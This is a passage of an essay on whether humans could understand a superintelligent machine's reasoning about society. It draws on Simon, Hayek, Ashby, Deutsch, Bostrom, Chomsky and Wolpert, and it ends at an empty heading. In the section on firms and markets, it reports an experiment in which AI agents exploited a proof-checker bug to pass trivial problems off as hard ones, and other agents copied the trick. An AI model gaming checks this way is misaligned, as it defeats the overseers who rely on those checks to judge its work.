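Simon also explained why such systems should be common. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable assemblies of ten parts, then joins them. The other builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part he adds, he takes about 4,000 times as long as the first to finish a watch. Complex things that grow out of stable parts are therefore much more likely to arise. Simon noted that when Alexander the Great died, his empire broke into some of the large pieces from which it had been built.

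Simon saw that people might have a biased view of this. If important complex systems lack such a structure, he wrote, they "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Analysing them would take more memory and computing power than people have, but Hibbard's machine would have plenty of both. Simon thought the world's real structure was at least half the reason people find it orderly, but he left open how much they were failing to see.

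Later writers doubted that near-decomposability is so common in society. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's account a pre-chaos view and suggests that many complexity theorists would now reject it for social processes. Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, recalled that the idea of hierarchy was challenged when researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations.

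The heat example can mislead when applied to cascades. Suppose each withdrawal in a town prompts 0.90 others there on average, so that the average run involves 10 people. Now add a weak link with a similar town, so that each withdrawal in either place also prompts 0.05 in the other. The average run doubles to 20 people, a third of them in the other town. The link is 18 times weaker than the influence within each town, but it has a large effect because it uses up half of the 0.10 gap between 0.90 and 1, the level at which runs would grow without limit. In calm conditions, when each withdrawal prompts few others, an analyst could safely study each town alone.

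A machine like Omniscience might make society less decomposable, and so help make its own reasoning hard to follow. Part of Simon's reasoning was that a person can hold only one conversation at a time and can't be friends with many people. Omniscience would talk to everyone at once, and could pass an idea from one city to another without any human tie between them.

### Explaining the principle

Hayek believed that people can often explain how a complex thing works without being able to explain its details. His example in *The Sensory Order*, a 1952 book on the mind, was the sea. Scientists may know everything about how waves form and travel, but they will probably never predict the shape of a wave at a particular place and moment. He called this kind of general account an "explanation of the principle".

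In essays of 1955 and 1964, Hayek applied the distinction to economics and other studies of complex phenomena. He thought such sciences could predict the kind of pattern that would appear but not the particular events. For example, an economist can predict that a low legal limit on rents will cause a shortage of flats without knowing who will fail to find one. In the 1964 essay, he suggested measuring a pattern's complexity by the smallest number of elements it needs to show its characteristic features, an idea related to description length.

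On this view, people already have short, useful statements about society and mostly lack data. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* finds a further problem implied by Hayek's method. A theory may be so incomplete that nobody could derive a full explanation from it, even with all the data. Hibbard's machine could supply the missing data by observing everyone. To complete the theory, it would have to work out how each circumstance changes the effect of the others, and the result might be the very long statement.

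Hayek also argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than they are. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings it falls under, and a classifier's by the number of different combinations of headings it has to tell apart. An object described under 40 yes-or-no headings scores 40, while its classifier has to distinguish more than a trillion combinations. Hayek extended this argument to explanation in general, and concluded that a brain can never fully explain its own working and that only a more complex brain could.

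If he was right, no individual could explain in detail a society of billions of brains. The same limit would apply to the machine, since it too is part of society.

However, Hayek measured the object and the classifier on different scales. Forty switches, each recording one answer, can be set in more than a trillion ways, but an engineer could describe the whole device on one page. A device can therefore tell many things apart without needing a long description. The odd-number rule is an extreme example, since it needs only one switch, which flips at every yes, to sort a trillion combinations into two groups.

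Hayek made an exception for something much like Hibbard's machine. He thought people who knew only the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that could predict how a brain would act. He compared it to a calculating machine, whose users cannot predict the answer but know that it will satisfy the conditions built into the machine. So Hayek accepted that a machine might explain details its makers could not explain without its help, but he still expected them to understand its principle.

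### How much variety control requires

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator selects the column, and together they give the outcome. The regulator's goal is to keep the outcome the same, whatever the disturbance.

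Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column. To get the same outcome again, the regulator must use a new column for each new row. With three columns, it runs out of fresh ones after three rows, and the fourth row brings a different outcome. In general,

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby summed up his law of requisite variety as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, if twelve kinds of rumour can threaten a bank and its manager has three possible responses, at least four different results are possible.

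Ashby concluded from this law that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, though people often said his control was total. Omniscience would escape that limit because it could send a different message to each person. The server's owner would still face the limit, and could not replace the server without losing most of its power to steer. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that a successful regulator must form a model of whatever it regulates. If so, a machine that steered society well would contain a model of society, and a detailed one if it steered person by person.

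None of this shows that the model must be too long for people. An exercise in Ashby's own book makes the point. The outcome is the regulator's number minus twice the disturbance, and the regulator must keep the outcome at 37. The solution is

response = 37 + 2 × disturbance

This one-line rule works for an unlimited number of disturbances. So although a regulator needs many possible responses, it may not need a long rule for choosing among them.

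The regulator may not even need many responses. Ashby extended the law to cases where different disturbances lead to the same outcome without the regulator's help. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of *k*. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison just by making more or fewer random movements. Similarly, a deposit guarantee is a single response to thousands of different rumours.

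### Automata seen from a distance

Even an irreducible process may have a short description if people ask for less detail. *Prediction* (2010) mentions the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the air of an office. Anyone can predict that the room will warm up when the heating comes on, although nobody could predict the path of a single molecule beyond a few collisions.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such summaries in all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and searched for a rule that would predict the blocks without reference to the cells. A rule counted as a success only if running the cells and then summarising them gave exactly the same result as summarising them first and then running the blocks. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they report finding a summary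 for 240 of the 256 automata.

One of the rules is a simple model of traffic on a single lane. Each black cell is a car, which moves forward whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and then needed only three kinds of block: empty road, freely moving traffic and jams. An observer can use this summary to follow the jams without knowing where any car is.

Another rule produces a pattern that looks random. The physicists grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks form a summary that follows a very simple rule, in which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. Changing a detail that the summary leaves out can have effects that spread through the original pattern without ever changing the summary.

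The researchers found no summary for the remaining 16 rules, though they suspected that a larger search would have succeeded. The result for rule 110 is weaker than it sounds. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 known for certain to be irreducible, because it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Its simplest summary records whether a certain sequence of five cells is present. That sequence can occur only at the start, so the summary correctly predicts that it will never come back, but this prediction is useless. The researchers found a more informative summary for another automaton that can carry out any computation. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated.

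*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description. It reports that rule 110 became much simpler and predictable when summarized, but doesn't mention how little the summary predicts.

The finding may not extend to societies, because Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute their success to the shortness of the original rule. For blocks of four cells, a complete table of what happens next takes 16,384 bits, but the eight bits of the original rule are enough to generate it. Such a table is highly repetitive, which they argue makes a summary likely. The 2004 letter therefore limits its conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. Unlike the cells in an automaton, which all follow the same rule, depositors differ from one another,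 and nobody has found a similarly short rule that generates their behavior.

The experiments do refute one possible argument for Hibbard's view, that because society is irreducible in detail, every useful account of it must be as long as the events themselves. The traffic model shows that a summary can omit almost all the detail and still be useful.

### What a short summary loses

A summary treats different situations as if they were the same, which does no harm if they call for the same decision. Suppose that at each of two banks, 1,000 of the 10,000 depositors have heard a rumour. At one bank these 1,000 people are strangers, and at the other they talk to each other every day. The summary "10% have heard the rumour" fits both banks. A minister deciding whether to guarantee all deposits can ignore the difference, but an official deciding which bank should get the only van of emergency cash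 can't, because a run is much more likely at the bank where the nervous customers talk to each other.

The official could improve the summary by adding one number, such as how many of a depositor's friends have heard the rumour. Economists often improve their theories this way. For Hibbard to be right, the official would have to keep making such additions, each improving accuracy a little, until the summary was too long for anyone to follow.

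A summary can also fit the records well and still mislead the people who act on it. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek discussed the belief that governments can secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He conceded that it was probably the only theory of widespread unemployment with strong statistical support, but he considered it false and thought acting on it had done great harm. He believed jobs depended on whether demand in each industry matched the workers there, which can't be seen from total spending. Many economists disagree with him about unemployment, but the danger he described is real whenever a government tries to change an outcome by adjusting a total.

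In decisions about individuals, the people whom the summary fits badly bear the loss. Birhane (2021) argues in *Automating Ambiguity* that AI systems reduce people's messy and changing lives to a single representation, and that people at the margins of society are harmed most when the systems fail. Birhane also holds that complex behaviour cannot, even in principle, be predicted precisely. If so, a longer description would not solve the problem. Hibbard could reply that his machine need only be more accurate than any summary a person could follow.

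The value of that extra accuracy depends on how strongly people influence each other. Suppose that 1,000 customers of a large bank are about to withdraw their money for reasons of their own, and that a machine can dissuade any it identifies. It identifies 800 of them using the rule with 41 numbers and 900 using the rule with 760,099 numbers, so the short rule misses 100 more. If each withdrawal prompts 0.50 others on average, each missed customer leads to two withdrawals, counting her own, and the short rule results in 200 extra withdrawals. If each withdrawal prompts 0.99 others, each missed customer leads to 100 withdrawals, and the short rule results in 10,000 extra.

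In the second situation, a bank would have a strong reason to use the long rule and take its reasoning on trust. But a deposit guarantee that brought the figure back down to 0.50 would remove most of that reason. Governments can sometimes choose institutions under which a rule people understand is good enough.

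## The case that the gap is only speed, memory and information

Even if the useful patterns in society have no short statement, people might still follow the machine's reasoning if they had enough time, computers and colleagues. Hibbard's argument has to rule this out, and the physicist David Deutsch has given the best-known reason to think it can't. He holds that humans are universal explainers, minds that can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls Deutsch's earlier work on quantum computers a major and lasting contribution to science.

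### Deutsch's argument

In the book, published in 2011, Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains. His answer has three steps:

1. Brains and computers are universal. Given enough time and memory, each can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. If Rees means that brains are too slow or hold too little, people can make up the difference with tools, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
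3. If he means a limit that no tool could remove, he is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

Deutsch concludes that humans can understand anything that can be explained. He also guesses that any genuine AI would be a universal explainer, and therefore a person. On this view, Hibbard's machine would be like a person with an enormous memory who thought very fast.

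The first step comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on an endless tape, and showed that one such machine could imitate all the others. Real computers can do the same computations until they run out of memory or time, and so can a person following rules with a notebook. A quantum computer can do some calculations faster, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory.

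In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch extended the argument to brains with special equipment for concepts that humans lack (Patel, in *David Deutsch*). He said any such equipment would have to work by exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so people could add one to their own brains.

Deutsch accepted that speed matters in practice. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and some versions would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argued that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

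He also separated understanding from calculation. If the laws of physics contained a function that no program could evaluate, physicists could not make some predictions, but they could still name the function, write it into their equations and understand its properties.

### A trillion steps by hand

A person could also, in principle, carry out an AI model's calculations by hand without understanding them. A large model does roughly two operations with each of its learned numbers for every word it produces, so a model with a hundred billion of these numbers does about a trillion operations to produce five words. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to do that many.

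If someone lived long enough to finish, she still might not know why the model chose those words. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. He imagined being in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. By following the rules, he could give answers that seemed to come from a native speaker, without understanding a word.

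Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system, made up of the man, the book and his notes, understands Chinese. But both sides can agree that the man himself doesn't, and a finance minister who carried out every step of an AI's forecast would be in the same position, following the steps without understanding the forecast.

The universality of computation shows that a person could carry out the AI's reasoning, given enough time, but not that she could grasp why the reasoning leads where it does. Deutsch does not claim that carrying out the reasoning amounts to understanding it, and this weakens the connection between the first step of his argument and his conclusion.

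A fast computer could help her more than a notebook would. She could run the AI's model of a bank run a million times, changing one fact each time, and look for patterns in the results. She might find that the run nearly always stops if the shopkeeper keeps taking the bank's cheques. If she could then predict the effect of a change she had not tried, she would be starting to follow the model. This works only if the results contain patterns short enough for her to notice.

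The minister's other option is to speed up and enlarge her own thinking, as Deutsch suggested to Patel, but no device can do this yet. Hibbard also expected enhanced humans to understand far more, so he and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Even if the minister could enlarge her mind, she would face the same problem as the machine when she had to explain her decision to colleagues who had not enlarged theirs.

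### Memory and software

Unlike Turing's universal machine, which has an endless tape, a brain has limited memory. This seems to limit what a person can understand, because some explanations may need more memory than a brain has. Deutsch replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory so easily, but people can store information outside the brain on paper and hard drives, which are cheap.

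A reader can relate only about four of the facts at once, and that limit, rather than storage, is probably what would stop her. The rule for predicting withdrawals that needs 760,099 numbers would take up about three megabytes, less than many photographs. Paper lets her work through more stages without increasing how much she can take in at each one. Deutsch's second step is therefore convincing for long explanations that divide into manageable stages, but much less so for any that don't.

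A separate difficulty is that a universal computer can run any program it is given, but doesn't come with every program. A 1990 desktop computer was universal in Turing's sense, yet it could not hold a conversation. An explainer has to think of explanations, or at least recognise good ones, so Deutsch's argument depends on human minds containing something that can eventually reach all of them. He believes humans acquired this ability in a single jump, but that is a conjecture and does not follow from anything Turing proved.

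People's ability to understand things seems to vary by degrees, which is a problem for the idea of a single jump. Patel pointed out that 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought that, apart from people with brain damage, they could learn to. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to do the work. Someone from a culture that cared little about logic would have to learn more than a language, but nothing in her brain would prevent it.

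Patel objected that identical twins adopted by different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that the brain's hardware matters. Deutsch replied that the cause might be some unidentified feature of the children that affects how adults treat them. This reply is weak because an unidentified cause could explain away almost any finding. But the twin correlation is also weak evidence for a limit on what people can understand. A difference in IQ shows that some people learn more easily than others, but slower learners may still come to understand the same things.

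Deutsch said his relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak, because they had been forced to migrate. But a minister who must decide overnight whether to close the banks doesn't have the years they had to learn.

### Whether a limit would be supernatural

The third step of Deutsch's argument treats "humans cannot understand it" as if it meant "nobody can explain it". But if a machine understood how a bank run would spread and people did not, the run would still have an ordinary explanation. Deutsch answers that the idea of a realm only superhumans could explain is as arbitrary as the gods of Greek myth, because people could invent such a realm to account for anything.

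He told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Logicians have done this in mathematics by proving that some questions have no decision procedure. The demand is fair, and Rees's suggestion does not meet it.

Hibbard's reason is that the model of society would be too big for a human brain. But tools can help with limits of size, so the dispute returns to Deutsch's second step.

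Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that Rees's view is more scientific than Deutsch's because natural selection designed human brains for reproducing, not for understanding black holes. This makes a limit on human understanding plausible but doesn't show where it lies. The imagined alien anthropologists reasoned in much the same way and were wrong about curved space-time.

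The article's more serious challenge to Deutsch concerns his own subject, physics. He thinks quantum mechanics makes sense if every possible outcome happens, each in a different universe. Most physicists disagree, and the article questions whether something hardly anyone else finds compelling counts as an explanation. Physicists have had the equations for a century, and all the tools they could want, but they still disagree about what the theory means. They can all use it, though, and can follow each other's arguments about it.

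### One scale for people and machines

The researchers at Google DeepMind who wrote *From AGI to ASI* put humans and superintelligent machines on a single scale. In this 2026 report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its performance averaged over every task that a computer could simulate, with simple tasks counting for more. In symbols,

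score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn in a task, and *K* is the task's Kolmogorov complexity in binary digits. A task with a 10-digit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-digit description. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds *K*. Genewein and colleagues use the score mainly to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with the typical person somewhere along it.

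Their list of the advantages of digital systems fits this picture:

- They can take in and put out information faster.
- They can think faster.
- They can hold more in working memory and memorise more.
- They can move from one computer to another.
- They can make exact copies of themselves, including their memories.
- They can share what they learn directly.

These advantages all grow as computers improve. Several are larger amounts of something people already have, although nobody can copy an expert.

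For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on the same task, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only 2010 technology, so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. Even 20,000 experts would do 200,000 years of work in ten years, which no individual could repeat.

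There could be a gap in understanding even if scores lie on a continuous scale. People's heights vary continuously, but only people above a certain height can reach a particular shelf. Two systems might have similar scores even though one can use concepts that the other could never learn. Genewein and colleagues themselves note that agents with similar scores may be good at very different things.

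The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that differences in speed could lead to different concepts. People think much faster than they can talk, so they have to compress what they know into general ideas. A machine that can send and receive enormous amounts of data has less need to compress, and might form different abstractions or none. If Lawrence is right, a machine in constant contact with everyone might never develop a concept such as "panic", because it could keep track of each frightened depositor separately.

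Alexander Lerchner, a member of the group, has instead hypothesized that today's AI systems can only recombine human concepts, because they learn mainly from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a modern system trained only on text from before Newton would work out general relativity. If the hypothesis is true, people already have all the concepts such a system uses, and it can surpass them only through speed and memory. Whether it is true remains an open question. Hibbard's machine would also learn from watching people, so it might not be limited to their concepts.

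### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Speed is a poor guide to what a better thinker can do when each added item doubles the work. Suppose a bank can send each customer one of two messages, and the best message for one customer may depend on what everyone else receives. With one customer there are two possibilities, with two there are four, and with *n* there are 2 to the power of *n*. If the machine tries every combination,

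extra customers = log₂(increase in speed)

A computer that tried a billion combinations a second could complete the search for 46 customers in a day. One that was a million times faster could complete it for 66. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if current trends continued for another decade, the world's effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold, counting better methods and bigger investments. That increase would add only 33 customers to the number a computer could handle in a day.

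For a bank with 50,000 customers, the number of combinations has about 15,000 digits. A machine that found a good plan would have to represent the problem differently, because no machine is fast enough to try them all. For example, it might discover that the customers fall into 2,500 groups of 20 that hardly affect each other. It could then try every combination within each group, about 2.6 billion in all, and finish in less than three seconds on the slower computer.

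Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. Strong programs search, but one that tried every line of play would soon run out of time, even on a very fast computer. Programs improved through better ways to judge positions and choose which moves to examine.

Mathematicians long believed that in some problems, no change of method could prevent this kind of growth. In one such problem, 3-SAT, there are *n* statements that may be true or false and a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. The task is to determine whether the statements can be made true or false in a way that meets every condition. The colouring problem about Pythagorean triples has this form.

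In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, it holds that in the hardest cases of 3-SAT, each added statement multiplies the work by some fixed factor greater than one, whatever the method. If that factor were 1.3, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 53 more statements in the same time.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the hypothesis false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 raised to a multiple of

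*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

This exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though extremely slowly. The average factor for each statement therefore approaches 1, and no increase in speed could have produced this improvement.

*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or about 28,000 pages. The model had found a better way to represent the problem, and people could learn it without reading all those pages once they had something to simplify. Within days, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted proofs designed to be simple. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation about a month after the first announcements.

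The discovery will not help anyone plan messages to bank customers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only when a problem has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 statements and conditions, far more than any computer could store. On problems of realistic size, a machine would have to find some special structure, such as the groups of 20.

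Deutsch can accept all of this, because he attributes such differences to software. A better way to represent a problem is a new idea, and people can learn new ideas. But then the gap would include ideas that the machine had and people did not, as well as speed, memory and information, and closing it would depend on whether people could learn those ideas. Anyone can understand that the bank's customers form 2,500 groups, but Hibbard's argument requires the machine to use a representation that works and that nobody could learn.

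### When the machine simply knows more

Part of the machine's advantage would be information that anyone could understand. Suppose it predicts a bank run on Thursday because it has read that a building firm will withdraw £80 million that morning and has heard several of the bank's staff tell relatives that the bank cannot pay. A minister who was told these two facts would see at once why the machine expected a run, and could have predicted it herself.

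A prediction that depended on ten million facts would take longer to explain, but it would not be a new kind of reasoning unless the facts changed each other's effects in ways no summary could capture.

Deutsch told Patel that he thought a program could make a fortune on the stock market by searching for trades too complicated for anyone else to look for. But he believed that most value in an economy comes from new ideas, such as the idea that people would want smartphones, and that only a system with general intelligence could anticipate those. He would therefore attribute some of the success of Hibbard's investor to searching more data than its rivals, and the rest to thinking like an inventive person.

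### Firms, markets and sciences

Human organisations already process more than any member can follow. A car company makes cars that no employee could design and build alone. The economist Glen Weyl counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences, according to the Harvard Gazette. Genewein and colleagues compare future economies of AI agents to financial markets, and expect these economies to behave in ways no participant could comprehend.

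Weyl's example of how people manage this is *kaizen*, a system Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. The factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. Weyl said that nobody could teach every worker everything that goes into making a car, so the company had to bet on which information mattered most.

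The comparison supports Deutsch's side. The 20,000 experts in the DeepMind test would have ordinary human thoughts, only a great many of them. If a machine matched the experts by running 20,000 copies of a system that thought much as people do and kept notes in English, its work would resemble that of a very productive research institute. Nobody could read all the notes, but a person could ask any copy what it was doing and why.

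The comparison fails for a machine whose parts cannot explain themselves. If a bridge collapses, investigators can ask the engineer why she chose that steel, the inspector why he approved the welds, and both of them what they would have done with a larger budget. An investigator can learn almost nothing from a single number in a trained network when it is separated from the hundred billion others.

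Organisations leave readable records because their members have to communicate in language. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. Copies of an AI could also share what they learn directly, by exchanging adjustments to their learned numbers. Both changes would save time, but a middle manager's report is often the only short account of what a department is doing, so a company without middle managers would have fewer such accounts.

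This difference is easy to overstate. Every trader who sold during a crash may be able to say why they sold, even if none of them knows why the market fell by a fifth. Similarly, each of the thousand analysts understood one neighbourhood, but none understood the bank run. Investigators can start from explanations of the parts, but someone still has to put them together.

People inside an organisation can also object to what it does. An accountant who understands her part in a fraud can refuse or go to the police, so a company's plans must be acceptable to at least some of the people who carry them out. Separate AI systems can sometimes play this role. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others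 copied the trick. Several agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually started a boycott, although they had no power to stop the cheats. In Hibbard's scenario, one mind would do all the reasoning, so there might be no separate members to notice that something was wrong.

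## The case that the gap is a difference in kind

A machine with far more speed, memory and information than any person might still think with the same ideas as people do. Those who expect a difference in kind mean something more, but they use the phrase for claims of very different strength:

- Closure: the machine uses concepts that no human could ever form.
- Unusable length: a human could form the machine's concepts, but only by working through a statement too long to be of any use.
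- Decisive amount: the machine uses ordinary concepts, but so fast, or on so many things at once, that it can do what people cannot.

Suppose a machine stops a bank run. It might phone 50,000 customers in one minute and give each of them the advice a good bank manager would have given, in which case its advantage would be one of quantity, though a decisive one. It might use a rule made up of 760,099 numbers, which a person could read aloud but not take in. Or it might use an idea that no one could grasp even after a lifetime of lessons.

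Hibbard's conclusion holds only if the machine's reasoning is beyond what human minds can grasp or too long for people to work through. If the machine were only faster, even decisively faster, people could still go through its reasoning afterwards at their own pace.

### Bostrom's comparison with animals

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence starts with a comparison to other animals. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, and probably at least as much raw computing power. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. None of these animals has acquired complex language or much ability to plan far ahead. Bostrom concludes that speed and numbers cannot explain human abilities, and he attributes much of the difference to particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far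 above people as people are above these animals.

*Superintelligence 5* notes that Bostrom also compares people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. For example, someone born with amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although her thinking is otherwise normal. Bostrom suggests that there may be useful abilities that every human lacks in the same way.

The amusia example is weaker evidence for closure than it first appears, because a woman with amusia can still form the concept of a melody. She can't recognize tunes effortlessly, but she can read a score and use software to tell whether two recordings contain the same tune.

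Bostrom expects quality of intelligence to matter most for problems whose parts all depend on one another and whose steps nobody can check separately. Such problems might need representations that are too deep or too complicated for present-day people "to discover or use effectively". That wording covers both reasoning that people cannot grasp at all (closure) and reasoning that is too long for them to use, and his argument does not show which to expect.

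Nick Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, what it can do by first building something better. Speed, collective and quality superintelligences have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. Humans have it too if they can build any of the three. But someone who builds a machine to solve a problem may be no closer to understanding the solution.

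### Whether the line can be crossed twice

How much the comparison with apes proves depends on what separates people from apes. In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that there is a sharp break between humans and other animals in reasoning about relations. Many animals can notice that two objects look alike, but they held that only humans can reason about a relation regardless of how the things it connects look. For example, a person can see that a depositor who joins a queue at a bank and a tourist who picks the fullest restaurant are both copying strangers who may know something.

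Some chimpanzees have passed simple tests of this ability. After researchers taught them to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different", chimpanzees that were shown two identical cups chose two identical shoes over a shoe and a ball. Penn and his colleagues thought animals could pass such tests by noticing how varied each display was. If they are right, evolution has produced at least one difference in kind, between human and animal reasoning, which makes a second, between AI and human reasoning, easier to imagine.

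In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On questions about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got roughly 68% correct. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children scored about 74% and the apes about half that. The researchers concluded that the main difference is young children's special gift for learning from others, rather than more intelligence of every kind.

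A species with that ability can keep what each generation discovers. People living 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but no algebra, and a modern child can learn algebra in a few years. Gaining that ability may therefore have put everything people can eventually teach one another within reach. That possibility is the best reason to doubt the comparison with apes. A chimpanzee learns little from a human teacher, but people learn a great deal from teachers, and the machine could be one. The experiment does not settle the matter, because tests for two-year-olds cannot measure how difficult a concept an adult could learn.

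DragonGod, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, holds, like Deutsch, that there is no higher level for a mind to reach once it is universal. On this view, an AI might quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, but probably none that humans would never solve. One commenter asked which part of this argument a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant. Another pointed out that a notation can be universal for whole numbers, because it can represent any of them, and still be unable to represent fractions. Human language might likewise be able to express every thought people can have, but not every possible thought.

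### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people may be able to solve, and mysteries, which human minds are not equipped to solve. His example is a rat that can learn simple patterns of turns in a maze but will never learn to turn right at every prime-numbered fork, however long it is trained.

Chomsky argues that the source of an ability also limits it. A child can learn a language from patchy evidence because she is born ready to consider some grammars and ignore others. If people have a similar built-in tendency to prefer certain scientific theories, there may be true theories they will never consider.

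But people can sometimes get around a built-in preference. An adult can use puzzle-solving to learn a code that breaks the rules of every human language, though she will be slow and may never use it fluently. A tendency to overlook certain theories also makes them hard to discover, but people may still be able to learn them from someone else. The rat in the maze could not understand prime numbers even if someone tried to explain them.

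In 1989, McGinn gave a more specific argument for closure, about how the brain produces consciousness. People learn about their own consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons. They learn about the brain through their senses, which detect only objects in space, and the theories they build on those observations add more things of the same sort. McGinn concluded that people cannot form a concept of whatever links the brain to consciousness, even though the link is natural.

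McGinn's argument is stronger than a general appeal to human limits because he identifies a specific subject and explains why each way of investigating it must fail. Nobody has given a comparable argument about society. People learn about bank runs, for example, from conversations, accounts, statistics and their own experience of fear. To extend McGinn's argument to society, someone would have to show that all of these sources leave out the same essential thing, and that no new instrument could supply it.

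### Whether human language is too narrow

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, extends the suspicion to all of mathematics and science. He argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have given early humans only the abilities they needed to survive on the African savanna. If a full account of reality requires an ability that was useless there, people probably do not have it. Wolpert accepts that people now do far more than their ancestors needed to. He credits writing, computers and other aids, but suspects that these extend the abilities people already had without adding new kinds of ability.

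He supports this with a calculation that he calls crude. Of the billions of species that have lived on Earth, every one except possibly our own has been unable to understand reality fully. Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If all *n* cases so far have had some feature,

chance that the next case has it = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Humans are plainly not a typical species in mathematics. If we assume they are typical, the chance that they are the exception among a billion species is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would give the same chance that humans can do long division, since no other species can.

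Wolpert points out that human mathematics has the same form as human speech. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite series of such statements. Reality may fit this form by luck, or people may notice only the part of reality that fits. Wolpert imagines an ant that can describe the universe only in scent trails and thinks itself lucky that the universe fits them. A single-celled paramecium cannot form the idea of a question, and he asks whether people lack some other idea that is just as basic.

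If Wolpert is right, people cannot understand some parts of reality because no finite string of symbols, however long, could express them. Hibbard's machine would have the same limit if it ran on a digital computer. A digital computer's memory is a finite string of zeros and ones, and each step of a program turns one such string into another. The machine's builders could avoid the limit only by using some other kind of hardware. Wolpert mentions proposals for machines that could compute things ordinary computers cannot, but nobody has built one.

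Wolpert also gives a social example, the flash crash of 2010, in which interactions between fairly simple trading programs wiped about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes, before prices recovered just as fast. He says nobody yet has a formal understanding of what happened. He expects stranger events when AI systems begin making automatic contracts with one another, because such contracts can carry out any computation and no general method can predict the results. However, this limit on prediction applies to every ordinary computer, including the one in Hibbard's scenario. It also falls outside Wolpert's own question, since people can describe things they cannot predict.

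### The missing example

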